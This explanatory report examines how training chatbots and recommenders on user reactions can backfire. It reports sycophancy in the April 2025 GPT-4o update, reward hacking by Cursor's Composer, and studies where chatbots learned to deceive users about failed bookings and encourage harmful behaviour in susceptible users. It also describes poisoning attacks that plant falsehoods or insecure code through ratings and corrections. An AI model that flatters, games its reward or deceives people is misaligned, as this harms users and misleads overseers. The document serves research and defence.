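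The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because scores of this kind have no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies, so a gap of 0.25 on its scale means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply in roughly 56 of 100 comparisons. Safety also declined slightly. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the reward model sometimes scored valid refusals too low.

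The version with the largest weight also ended chats needlessly, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart. The log did not record whether users gave the heart because of the goodbye or were leaving anyway.

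However, farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. The version with the largest weight wrote about 20,800 more "bye" replies per million than the original. If each had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would add about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, the change Han and colleagues found most visible, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so training on its scores did little to reward accuracy.

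Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. When the share of replies a person hearted was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of returning were 8% higher. People who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return, so this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return. Even if earning hearts does have that effect, the experiment raised the share by only 0.028 percentage points, which would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02% at the same rate.

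### Signals that Meta stopped short of optimising

Another Meta team was more cautious about training on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained separate models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the person would write again within ten minutes, but found these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

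Part of the problem was the timing of reactions. When the chatbot asks a clarifying question and then gives a good answer, people tend to rate only the answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. People also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, and the same bias made Meta AI say goodbye. The reward models could also predict reactions from the earlier conversation, without using the reply. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the topic was enough to predict the reaction. The models could also base their predictions on a person's good mood earlier in the chat.

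The team therefore made annotators' preferences the main reward and used the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance of continuing only as extra scores when choosing training examples. Even so, only seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in live tests. The other, version 12, left the number of engaged users almost unchanged and reduced how much they used the product by 2.9%. Before its release, the reward model had scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, a higher rate than for any successful version. On conversations from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now tries to keep the win rate on users' conversations below 65%.

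Nie and colleagues also found a feedback path that bypasses the reward model. They removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, so emojis could not directly earn reward. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers attribute this to the conversation histories used as prompts, since a language model tends to imitate the style of earlier turns. Some of those turns come from previous versions of the chatbot, so a habit can pass from one version to the next even if no user rewards it.

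All the live tests measured engagement, which was also the goal of training. The results are evidence that the method can make people use the characters more, but not that people benefited from the extra use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

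OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company says that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable replies. It believes the update as a whole weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

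Before the release, OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and the small group of people who tried the new version in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. These live tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use. If people like being agreed with, both the new reward and the live test meant to check it will favour a more agreeable model.

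By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behaviour in use to change its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the process took about a day.

The thumbs ratings may have been only one of several causes of the failure. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier chats and added fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the failure in combination. Suppose the combined reward originally scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.6, so separate tests would show no problem. All three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2.

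OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the system message used at launch also had unintended effects. OpenAI's account does not compare versions with and without the thumbs reward, so it cannot show how much that reward contributed. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence on this point because its three versions differed only in the weight given to the reaction.

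### What OpenAI has changed and measured since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when live tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to people who try the model by hand. OpenAI had already said it would change its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. That may reduce the reward for momentary flattery, but the simulations of recommenders suggest that training for long-run results can also create an incentive to change what people want.

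OpenAI published its first measurements of sycophancy in August 2025, alongside GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The baseline was a later GPT-4o than the version OpenAI had withdrawn. The figures are OpenAI's own. The two models differ in many ways, so the figures do not show which change reduced sycophancy.

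OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to help ChatGPT recognise and respond to distress. In October 2025, it reported that this work had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. Experts helped decide what a good reply was, whereas a thumbs rating leaves that to the person in distress. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the new model was safer than its predecessor in tests on difficult requests drawn from real use. Those tests mainly concerned harmful requests and unnecessary refusals, so they are little help in judging whether sycophancy has continued to fall.

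OpenAI did not stop learning from users' reactions, since it continued to train GPT-5's router on them.

Users' reactions to a less sycophantic model can also be hard to interpret. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the release of GPT-5 showed that even people without AI-related delusions can form strong bonds with a particular model. Some users may therefore give bad ratings just after a replacement because they miss the old model's personality, however good the new replies are.

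### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programmers give coding assistants more concrete feedback, because they either keep a piece of code or remove it. Cursor uses these reactions to train Composer and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson and colleagues explain that each cycle draws on billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) from people's use of the current version. The team tests each update before release, including on the company's own benchmark, to catch serious declines.

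Because the cycle is short, the training data come from almost the same model that the team is updating. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a very large batch of conversations.

In Cursor's live test of Composer, users kept slightly more edits and complained slightly less, but waiting time also fell by 10.3%. Some of the drop in complaints may therefore have come from faster replies instead of better code.

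Besides the rise in invalid tool calls, the team has described a second case of reward hacking, involving clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing any. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and loses 1 if she removes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success is worth −0.2 points on average, so asking scores better. That may be reasonable once, when the request is unclear. But if the task is still difficult after she answers, another question again scores better than an edit, and the reward never penalizes repeated questions.

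Jackson and colleagues say that this would have made Composer's rate of editing fall steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

The share of edits that programmers keep might not have revealed the problem. Suppose Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which programmers keep 90%, and 20 difficult ones, of which they keep 40%. The overall share is 80%. If Composer stops attempting the difficult edits, the share rises to 90%, although Composer does less of the work.

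Training on hearts discouraged Meta AI from asking follow-up questions, because people often give hearts at the end of a chat. Cursor's reward for Composer penalised bad code, which encouraged the model to ask clarifying questions. These effects depended on when people react or what the software counts, and had little to do with whether a question would have helped.

### Can real users keep the reward honest?

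The Cursor team argues that raising a reward leads to a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. This is correct but nearly circular, because if "better" means closer to what users want, the conclusion is already in the premise. Whether a reward captures what users want is a factual question, and the team's own two cases show that an ordinary decision about logging or scoring can prevent it from doing so.

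Jackson and colleagues also make the practical argument that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use. They reason that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real people are trying to finish their work and will object, so every attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for failures that annoy people immediately, such as an assistant that keeps asking questions. Even in that example, they report noticing a fall in the number of edits, which they had to monitor separately from the reward.

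The argument is weaker when people like the unwanted behaviour. The Meta AI version that said goodbye too often received the most hearts, and people in the live test of the GPT-4o update seemed to like it. In both cases, the reaction the company was counting did not reveal the problem, and the companies found it by reading replies or watching wider use.

"What users want" can also mean what they approve of now or what they would approve of if they knew more. A programmer may keep a piece of code for months before she discovers a security flaw in it. Training on her behaviour during the first hour would reward that code, even if that behaviour were recorded perfectly. The Cursor team expects longer tasks to help, because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit, though less often.

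Finally, the reward is an average over many people, so a change can raise it while harming a few.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far training a chatbot on users' reactions could lead it to manipulate and deceive them. Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so they used language models to play the users and rate the replies. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

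In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and the researchers labelled the highest-rated conversations good and the lowest-rated ones bad. They then trained the chatbot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely, and repeated the process with the new version. They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
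| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage the behaviour |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time | A choice to try it, which the simulated user then enjoys | To leave out the risks |
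| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's views | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved acceptably, with some exceptions in the third setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

At first, every simulated user rated harmful replies highly, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the others properly.

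To see why such a small minority matters, suppose susceptible users approve of 90% of replies that encourage them and 30% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 10% and 70%, respectively.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Honest with everyone | 69.2% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 70.4% |

Treating the two groups differently brings the most reward, however small the minority is. A live test that measured average approval would show an improvement of 1.2 percentage points and no sign of harm.

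The chatbot can behave this way only if it has some clue about whom it is talking to. In the main experiment, the clue came from a description of each user, which could imply, for example, that the person was gullible or depended on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the description did not have to be this obvious for the effect to occur. Real chatbots can get such clues from a person's writing or from memories of earlier chats. OpenAI said that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

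The simulated reactions are the weakest part of this evidence. The researchers wrote the instructions that made users reward harmful replies, and they describe the third setting as unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real people sometimes react this way, whether because they want approval, focus on the short term, don't know what the software did, or are deliberately trying to mislead it. It seems likely that some people do, but the experiment cannot show how common they are or how quickly a commercial chatbot would learn to recognise them.

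### Safeguards that failed or moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour decreased only a little. But the chatbot did better on standard tests, so developers who relied on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still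 learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually have discovered a false claim of success, but they might never suspect that a remark about the weather was hiding an error.

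Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were also a poor check, often showing no change even when all the simulated users had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of the users had done so, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original's. Such tests use general prompts, which seldom contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could detect another general shift like the one in GPT-4o but miss a change confined to a few users.

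The researchers also asked the trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, to see whether it would then reject the harmful advice. It almost never did, and its reasoning usually justified the advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what she had said.

### Later tests with more models

These experiments used models from 2024. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that the results do not carry over uniformly. They adapted three of the four settings, leaving out the booking assistant, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half of the simulated users susceptible, so they did not repeat the test in which only 2% were susceptible. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated susceptible users than others.

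Larger models were less harmful in the therapy setting (rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84) but more harmful in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the models that they were therapists was enough to remove the link between size and harm. To get close to the therapy result, the researchers also had to describe the susceptible users as vulnerable and remove differences in how the two groups of users wrote. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are also better at detecting and exploiting a subtle wish for approval.

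Safety training appeared to explain why larger models were less prone to becoming harmful in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful behavior. The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, whereas Williams and colleagues picked the most extreme conversations from a pool of 160. A harmful reply that a model writes 1% of the time has a 5% chance of appearing among five replies and an 80% chance of appearing among 160, where a high rating would make it a training example.

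To check the 2026 study's measure of harm, its three authors also rated 150 replies themselves. The language model that served as judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another. The simulated users' ratings were less well supported, since a second language model often disagreed with them.

Harmful replies could earn high ratings, but in the therapy and advice settings, replies that asked the user a question also tended to score better. A chatbot could therefore increase its reward without encouraging anyone to do something dangerous.

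Developers would have struggled to predict which models were at risk. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all treated the two groups of users alike at first, but the smallest became much more harmful than the others. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that the researchers compared with the results predicted harm poorly. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it well in the advice setting, where models had to infer from a user's writing that she wanted approval, but not in the therapy setting, where the prompt described the user as easily persuaded.

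## Deliberate manipulation of feedback

*Feedback poisoning* is giving false feedback on purpose to change what a system learns. The simulated users who rewarded harmful replies were not doing this, because the replies did please them. Unlike reward hacking, feedback poisoning requires a person with a motive, such as a spammer or a seller.

Some attackers can write training examples directly. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls just 1% of the messages used to train the spam filter SpamBayes can make it useless. An ordinary chatbot user has less power because she chooses what to ask and how to rate the reply but doesn't write it. She can reward a false statement only if the chatbot makes it.

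According to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), many people have considered users' ratings safe to train on because honest users should outnumber any attacker, users can't dictate the model's replies, and earlier research suggested that training on preferences changes a model's tone more than its knowledge.

### False reports and fake clicks

Email providers faced deliberate manipulation of feedback long before chatbot developers did, because they let users correct the spam filter. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of these corrections at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from accounts they had broken into, which let them keep sending spam for longer. The paper's detection method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts.

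*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter in this way between late November 2017 and early 2018, but gives no figures for their effect. People also use false feedback to harm others. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app stores' rankings.

Deliberate manipulation of feedback in recommender systems is called *shilling*. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes it as adding fake user profiles, with ratings, reviews or likes, to influence how often the system recommends certain items. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that groups of fraudsters on the Chinese shopping site Taobao use fake clicks to make a poor product look related to popular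 ones, so the site recommends it to more customers.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) measured the effects of false ratings on Amazon in *The Market for Fake Reviews*. Between October 2019 and June 2020, their research assistants found about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. Reviewers bought the product, gave it five stars and got their money back.

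After recruiting began, the products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The products also sold better and moved up in Amazon's search results. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but the other gains lasted more than a month.

Price cuts or advertising could explain some of the extra sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted large numbers of reviews. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions got little benefit from those reviews, so their products served as a comparison group. The researchers concluded that the fake reviews themselves had raised sales.

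After the sellers stopped recruiting, sales fell significantly and the share of one-star reviews rose, so the early lead in ratings and sales did not sustain itself. Feedback from genuine customers therefore seems to have corrected some of the false feedback, but only after those customers had bought the product.

The correction may come too late to make cheating unprofitable. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, He and colleagues calculate that a fake review pays for itself if it brings in about 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review must bring in 8.1, so sellers have more reason to cheat when their production costs are low. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average.

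These paid reviews were hard to detect because they came from real American customers who had bought the product and reviewed others before. Shoppers also struggle to identify products with such reviews. UCLA Anderson Review reports an experiment in which shoppers repeatedly trusted products with paid reviews and suspected honest products.

Automated detection is improving. Yu and colleagues' detector looks for groups of accounts that act on the same products, and its F1 score was at least 13.8% higher than those of earlier methods for fake clicks and 3.1% higher for fake ratings. But attackers are adapting too. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, by Feng, Yang and colleagues, describes newer attacks that are harder to find because they use few fake profiles and imitate honest users' behaviour.

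### Teaching a chatbot through ratings

In a paper first posted in July 2025 and revised in 2026, Hillel and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user's ratings could change a language model's claims or behavior. They aimed to make the model present invented animals as real, repeat false financial news and write code that skips a standard security check.

The researchers simulated a feedback log of 2,000 examples, of which 200 were malicious and the rest came from a public data set. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to make upvoted replies more likely and downvoted ones less likely. They checked their results on a second model of the same size.

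To find an upper limit, the researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the training data. The trained model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general ability fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The next table shows the results when the attacker could only choose requests and rate the model's own replies. Each multiple-choice question offered one sound answer and one planted answer.

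| Attacker's aim | Planted answer chosen, before | Planted answer chosen, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% | 51% to 65% | Model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Model kept its original answers |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% insecure |

General ability again hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have noticed nothing.

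The multiple-choice results overstate how far the model adopted the planted falsehoods. It chose the planted answer 51% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing, which shows only that it had lost its preference for the truth. On invented animals and financial news, the model kept its original open-ended answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were malicious. When 5,000 of 10,000 were malicious, it gave planted answers 16% of the time.

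Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does occasionally is easier than overwriting what it knows. This makes the coding result the most worrying of the three, since programmers ask for code in open-ended requests.

The training method also affected the results. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the attack on invented animals produced planted answers in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. These effects are much smaller than the main results, although the paper calls them comparable.

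Honest feedback gave limited protection. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. The researchers think this is because malicious examples all push the model in one direction, while honest feedback on other subjects does little to push it back.

### Corrections to coding assistants

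Some products let users correct an answer as well as rate it. A user who corrects an answer writes part of the training example herself, which makes her more like an attacker with direct access to the training data. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) showed this in *FDI* with two coding assistants that they built or rebuilt on their own computers.

The first assistant stored users' corrected code and showed similar examples to GPT-3.5 when it answered later requests. It accepted a correction only if the change was small and the request differed from earlier ones, and it rejected code with syntax errors. Even so, 88 of 94 malicious corrections passed its filters. Depending on the search method, the assistant retrieved at least one of them for 52% or 64% of 340 test requests. The whole attack succeeded less often, producing the harmful command, malicious link or spam message the attacker wanted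 for between 0.6% and 8.8% of requests.

The second assistant trained on corrections in five successive batches. Sun and colleagues added nine malicious examples to the last batch of about 85,000. Afterwards, when a user's code contained a particular ordinary-looking line, the assistant made the planted suggestion, such as using an outdated security protocol, 21% to 69% of the time.

When the malicious examples made up 0.01% of the first batch, the planted behaviour disappeared within four further rounds of clean training. When they made up 1%, it still appeared in 31% to 96% of cases. An attacker could also restore it by submitting more malicious corrections.

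### Would this work on a deployed product?

Neither team attacked a commercial system. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate, and they contacted major providers about the problem.

The risk from a small number of false ratings depends on how much honest feedback there is. Meta trained its model of Love reactions on a million examples, so 100 false ones would be 0.01% of the total, a hundredth of the lowest share that Hillel and colleagues report. NVIDIA's internal assistant collected 1,224 ratings in three months, so adding 100 false ones would make them about 8% of the total. Fewer people could attack an internal assistant, but each could have far more influence on it.

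Large chatbots usually have further protection because users' ratings are often only one of several rewards in their training. A few hundred ratings on one subject may hardly affect the combined reward, though neither study tested this.

The evidence on model size is also limited, because the largest model that either team trained had 7 billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues found that GPT-5 could be led to produce the planted statements in 43% of trials. An attacker would therefore have planted statements to reward, but this finding does not show that rewarding them would change GPT-5.

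On this evidence, an attacker with a few accounts seems unlikely to make a leading chatbot assert an invented fact. The attacker could more plausibly teach it insecure coding habits, or manipulate a small assistant that stores users' corrections for reuse.

### Limits on each account

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples one user can contribute, or giving each additional report less weight. Suppose 1,000 honest users send two reports each, while an attacker sends 100 false reports from each of ten accounts. A third of all reports are then false. If the company counts at most five reports per account, the false share falls to 2.4%, and the attacker needs 200 accounts to bring it back to a third.

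However, attackers can buy accounts, and Bursztein says such limits have helped create the black market for them. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten malicious accounts among 100,000 would be enough to reach the 0.01% in their training experiment.

The limit also discards many reports from honest people who have a lot to report. If a company has only four Welsh-speaking employees and each reports 15 mistakes in the assistant's Welsh, the company would count only five reports from each, or 20 of the 60. The other employees, who send two reports each, would have all of theirs counted.

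### Records of where feedback came from

A company that stores the source of each rating can look for suspicious accounts and remove their feedback later. A review site like Amazon can just delete a fake review, but deleting a rating from a log doesn't undo its effect on a language model already trained on it. To undo that effect, the company has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

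Sun and colleagues suggest collecting feedback from trusted users, such as those with verified accounts, and treating feedback that differs from theirs as suspect. But feedback from honest minorities also differs from the majority's. If most trusted users work in English, reports from a new office in Brazil may look abnormal. A class of students who all report the same fault may look like a group organised to manipulate the system.

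The method for detecting false "not spam" votes had a false positive rate of 0.17%, so a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. The owners of the compromised accounts were also victims, and they would lose their own votes if the provider ignored every vote from those accounts.

Detectors that examine the examples instead of the accounts did badly against the attacks on coding assistants. Sun and colleagues tested three such detectors on two batches, one with 1% malicious examples and one with none.

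| Detector | Honest feedback discarded when there was no attack | Malicious content found |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 35.1% | 4% to 44% |
| Spectral signatures | 2.2% | 2% to 3% |
| ONION | 46.0% | 18% to 55% |

Discarding feedback at random would have worked about as well as activation clustering or ONION. A company that used either method would lose a third or more of its honest feedback even if nobody attacked it.

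### Independent checks

A company can also have another person or model check whether the feedback is right, which can catch obvious cases. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for a harmful answer it should have refused. The user may simply have wanted the answer, but a safety check could keep that praise out of the training data either way.

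Checks are less reliable when the user knows something that the judge doesn't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without a user's feedback. Feedback made the model significantly more likely to fix the problem. But when the fix depended entirely on the feedback, language models acting as judges often failed to recognise it and preferred the worse answer.

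If an employee reports that a rule changed yesterday, a judge that has only the old rule may reject her correction as false. This kind of filter is most likely to wrongly reject feedback from people with unusual knowledge, whose feedback is often the most useful.

Bursztein also advises comparing each new version with the old one on the same traffic, and testing it on a curated set of examples before release. Neither step requires discarding any user's feedback. But a test set can reveal an attack only if it covers the subject attacked, and the general ability test in *LLM Hypnosis* missed every attack.

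### Waiting before training

A delay before training on feedback gives a company time to investigate and makes it harder for an attacker to learn quickly what worked. The delay may have to be long. Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete suspect reviews, while Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours.

The wait delays honest reports too. If a fault affects everybody, the company will probably learn of it some other way, but a fault that affects only screen reader users may appear only in their feedback. A company could shorten the wait for reports that its staff can reproduce, which would help these users if somebody on the staff has a screen reader.

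## How to tell whether a feedback loop is at work

Developers usually test a recommender on a held-back part of its log. This seldom reveals a feedback loop, because the deployed system shaped the test data too.

Suppose the help desk's log covers 1,000 searches about VPN problems. The assistant showed article A in 900 of them and article B in the other 100. People click on A 40% of the time when they see it, and on B 60% of the time, so the log holds 360 clicks on A and 60 on B. A common test counts how often a model's first choice matches the article the person clicked on. A model that always picks A matches 360 of the 420 clicks and scores 86%. A model that always picks B scores 14%, although it would get 600 clicks per 1,000 searches and the first model would get only 400.

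The score even rises as the feedback loop gets stronger. If the next version shows A in 990 of 1,000 searches, a model that always picks A scores almost 99% on the new log, while total clicks fall from 420 to 402.

*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) treats the deployed model as a confounder in such tests and corrects for it using propensities, the chances of exposure. Dividing each article's clicks by its propensity gives 360 / 0.9 = 400 for A and 60 / 0.1 = 600 for B, which ranks them correctly. But in the second log, B has only ten exposures, so one extra click raises its estimate by 100. *KuaiRand* (2022), which introduces a data set of randomly exposed videos, mentions this high variance as a known weakness of such corrections.

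Real tests may not reverse the order of two models as neatly as this example does. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) cites theoretical work by Cañamares and Castells in which algorithms sometimes ranked differently on observed data than on complete data.

### How often researchers test more than one round

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, reviewed research on remedies for bias in these loops. They collected 347 records from the preprint site arXiv, two scientific databases and an earlier paper's reading list. After screening titles and abstracts, partly with a language model, they read 216 papers in full. They kept a study if the system trained on cases it had selected and the researchers applied a remedy for bias and tested it in a simulation with repeated updates or in a live experiment.

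Only 24 studies qualified, 22 of them about recommenders. Fourteen used simulation alone, seven used live A/B tests alone, and three used both. Seven of the ten studies with live tests reported only performance measures, such as click rates, which can show whether a remedy pleased users or attracted clicks but not whether it made exposure fairer.

Stoecker and colleagues conclude that the long-term fairness of most remedies remains unclear. They cite a survey of research on popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model, and a simulation in which remedies that worked at first failed later. They also found no widely used simulator that would make results comparable. They searched few databases, so their count of 24 does not cover the whole field. They also counted ordinary A/B tests as tests of a loop, though in many such tests the two versions share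 training data.

The review adds that the hard part is to find out whether an item's popularity comes from its quality or from its exposure.

### Random exposures

The most direct way to separate the two is to choose some exposures at random. On 1% of VPN searches, the software picks A or B with equal probability instead of using the model's scores, and shows it in the usual position. It marks these exposures in the log and keeps them out of ordinary training. After 100,000 searches, each article has had about 500 random exposures, and we would expect about 200 clicks on A and 300 on B.

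The help desk compares these rates with the model's predictions and repeats the comparison after each retraining. If A's share of ordinary exposures keeps rising while its click rate in the random sample stays at 40%, the ranking is the more likely cause, because readers have not come to like A more.

Random insertions can also work for whole groups of items. *When Category Means Move* (2026) uses them to audit recommendation logs, and warns that biased rankings of categories can misallocate exposure while appearing objective.

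With 2,000 articles instead of two, 1,000 random exposures would average one for every two articles. The help desk could still use them to judge the model as a whole. It could also choose at random among the 20 most plausible articles, but it would learn nothing about the rest. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) describes clean, unbiased data as often impractical to obtain. People who see random suggestions have also used the assistant before, so it may already have shaped their habits.

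### A group without the system

Keeping some people off the system for a long time can show whether it changes habits. Suppose a company gives a random 2% of employees a plain keyword search instead of its assistant for a year, leaves their clicks out of the assistant's training data, and compares them with the other employees every month. In January, the ten most-read articles account for 50% of reading in both groups. By December, they still account for 50% in the group without the assistant but 70% in the group with it, so the assistant has raised the top ten articles' share by 20 percentage points.

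This comparison measures the assistant's total effect, but not how much of that effect came from retraining. Reading could also have become more concentrated because employees came to trust the suggestions and followed them more often.

The two groups also influence each other. An employee with the assistant may recommend an article to a colleague without it. If the keyword search ranks articles by click counts from the whole company, the assistant's choices also affect the other group's search results. Both effects would make the measured difference too small. In a company of 500, 2% is ten people, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. A bigger group would mean withholding a useful tool from more people, as when a hospital leaves patients unscored.

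### A frozen copy of the model

To isolate the effect of retraining, the operator can keep a frozen copy of January's model and randomly assign each user to either that copy or a version that retrains every month on its own users' responses. If the difference between the two groups grows over the year, the growth comes from the retraining.

The frozen copy also needs frozen inputs. If it ranks articles partly by current click counts, its behaviour changes with the log even though its weights do not. Sculley and colleagues describe keeping a fixed version of an unstable input until engineers have checked its replacement. The fixed version may go out of date, and somebody has to maintain several versions at once.

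The comparison also becomes harder to interpret as the frozen model goes out of date. When the VPN supplier redesigns its login window, only the retrained model can adapt. Retraining may then raise the click rate even as it narrows what people read. A third model, retrained only on the random exposures, could help because it would learn about the redesign from data that the ranking had not selected. If reading became more concentrated only under the model trained on the ordinary log, the redesign would be an unlikely explanation. However, the third model would have far less data, which could also make it behave differently.

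An operator that does not want to show anyone an old model's recommendations can run a copy of the model in the background and record what it would have shown. This shows how much the old model's rankings differ from the current model's, but not how people would have responded to them.

### Records of what the system influenced

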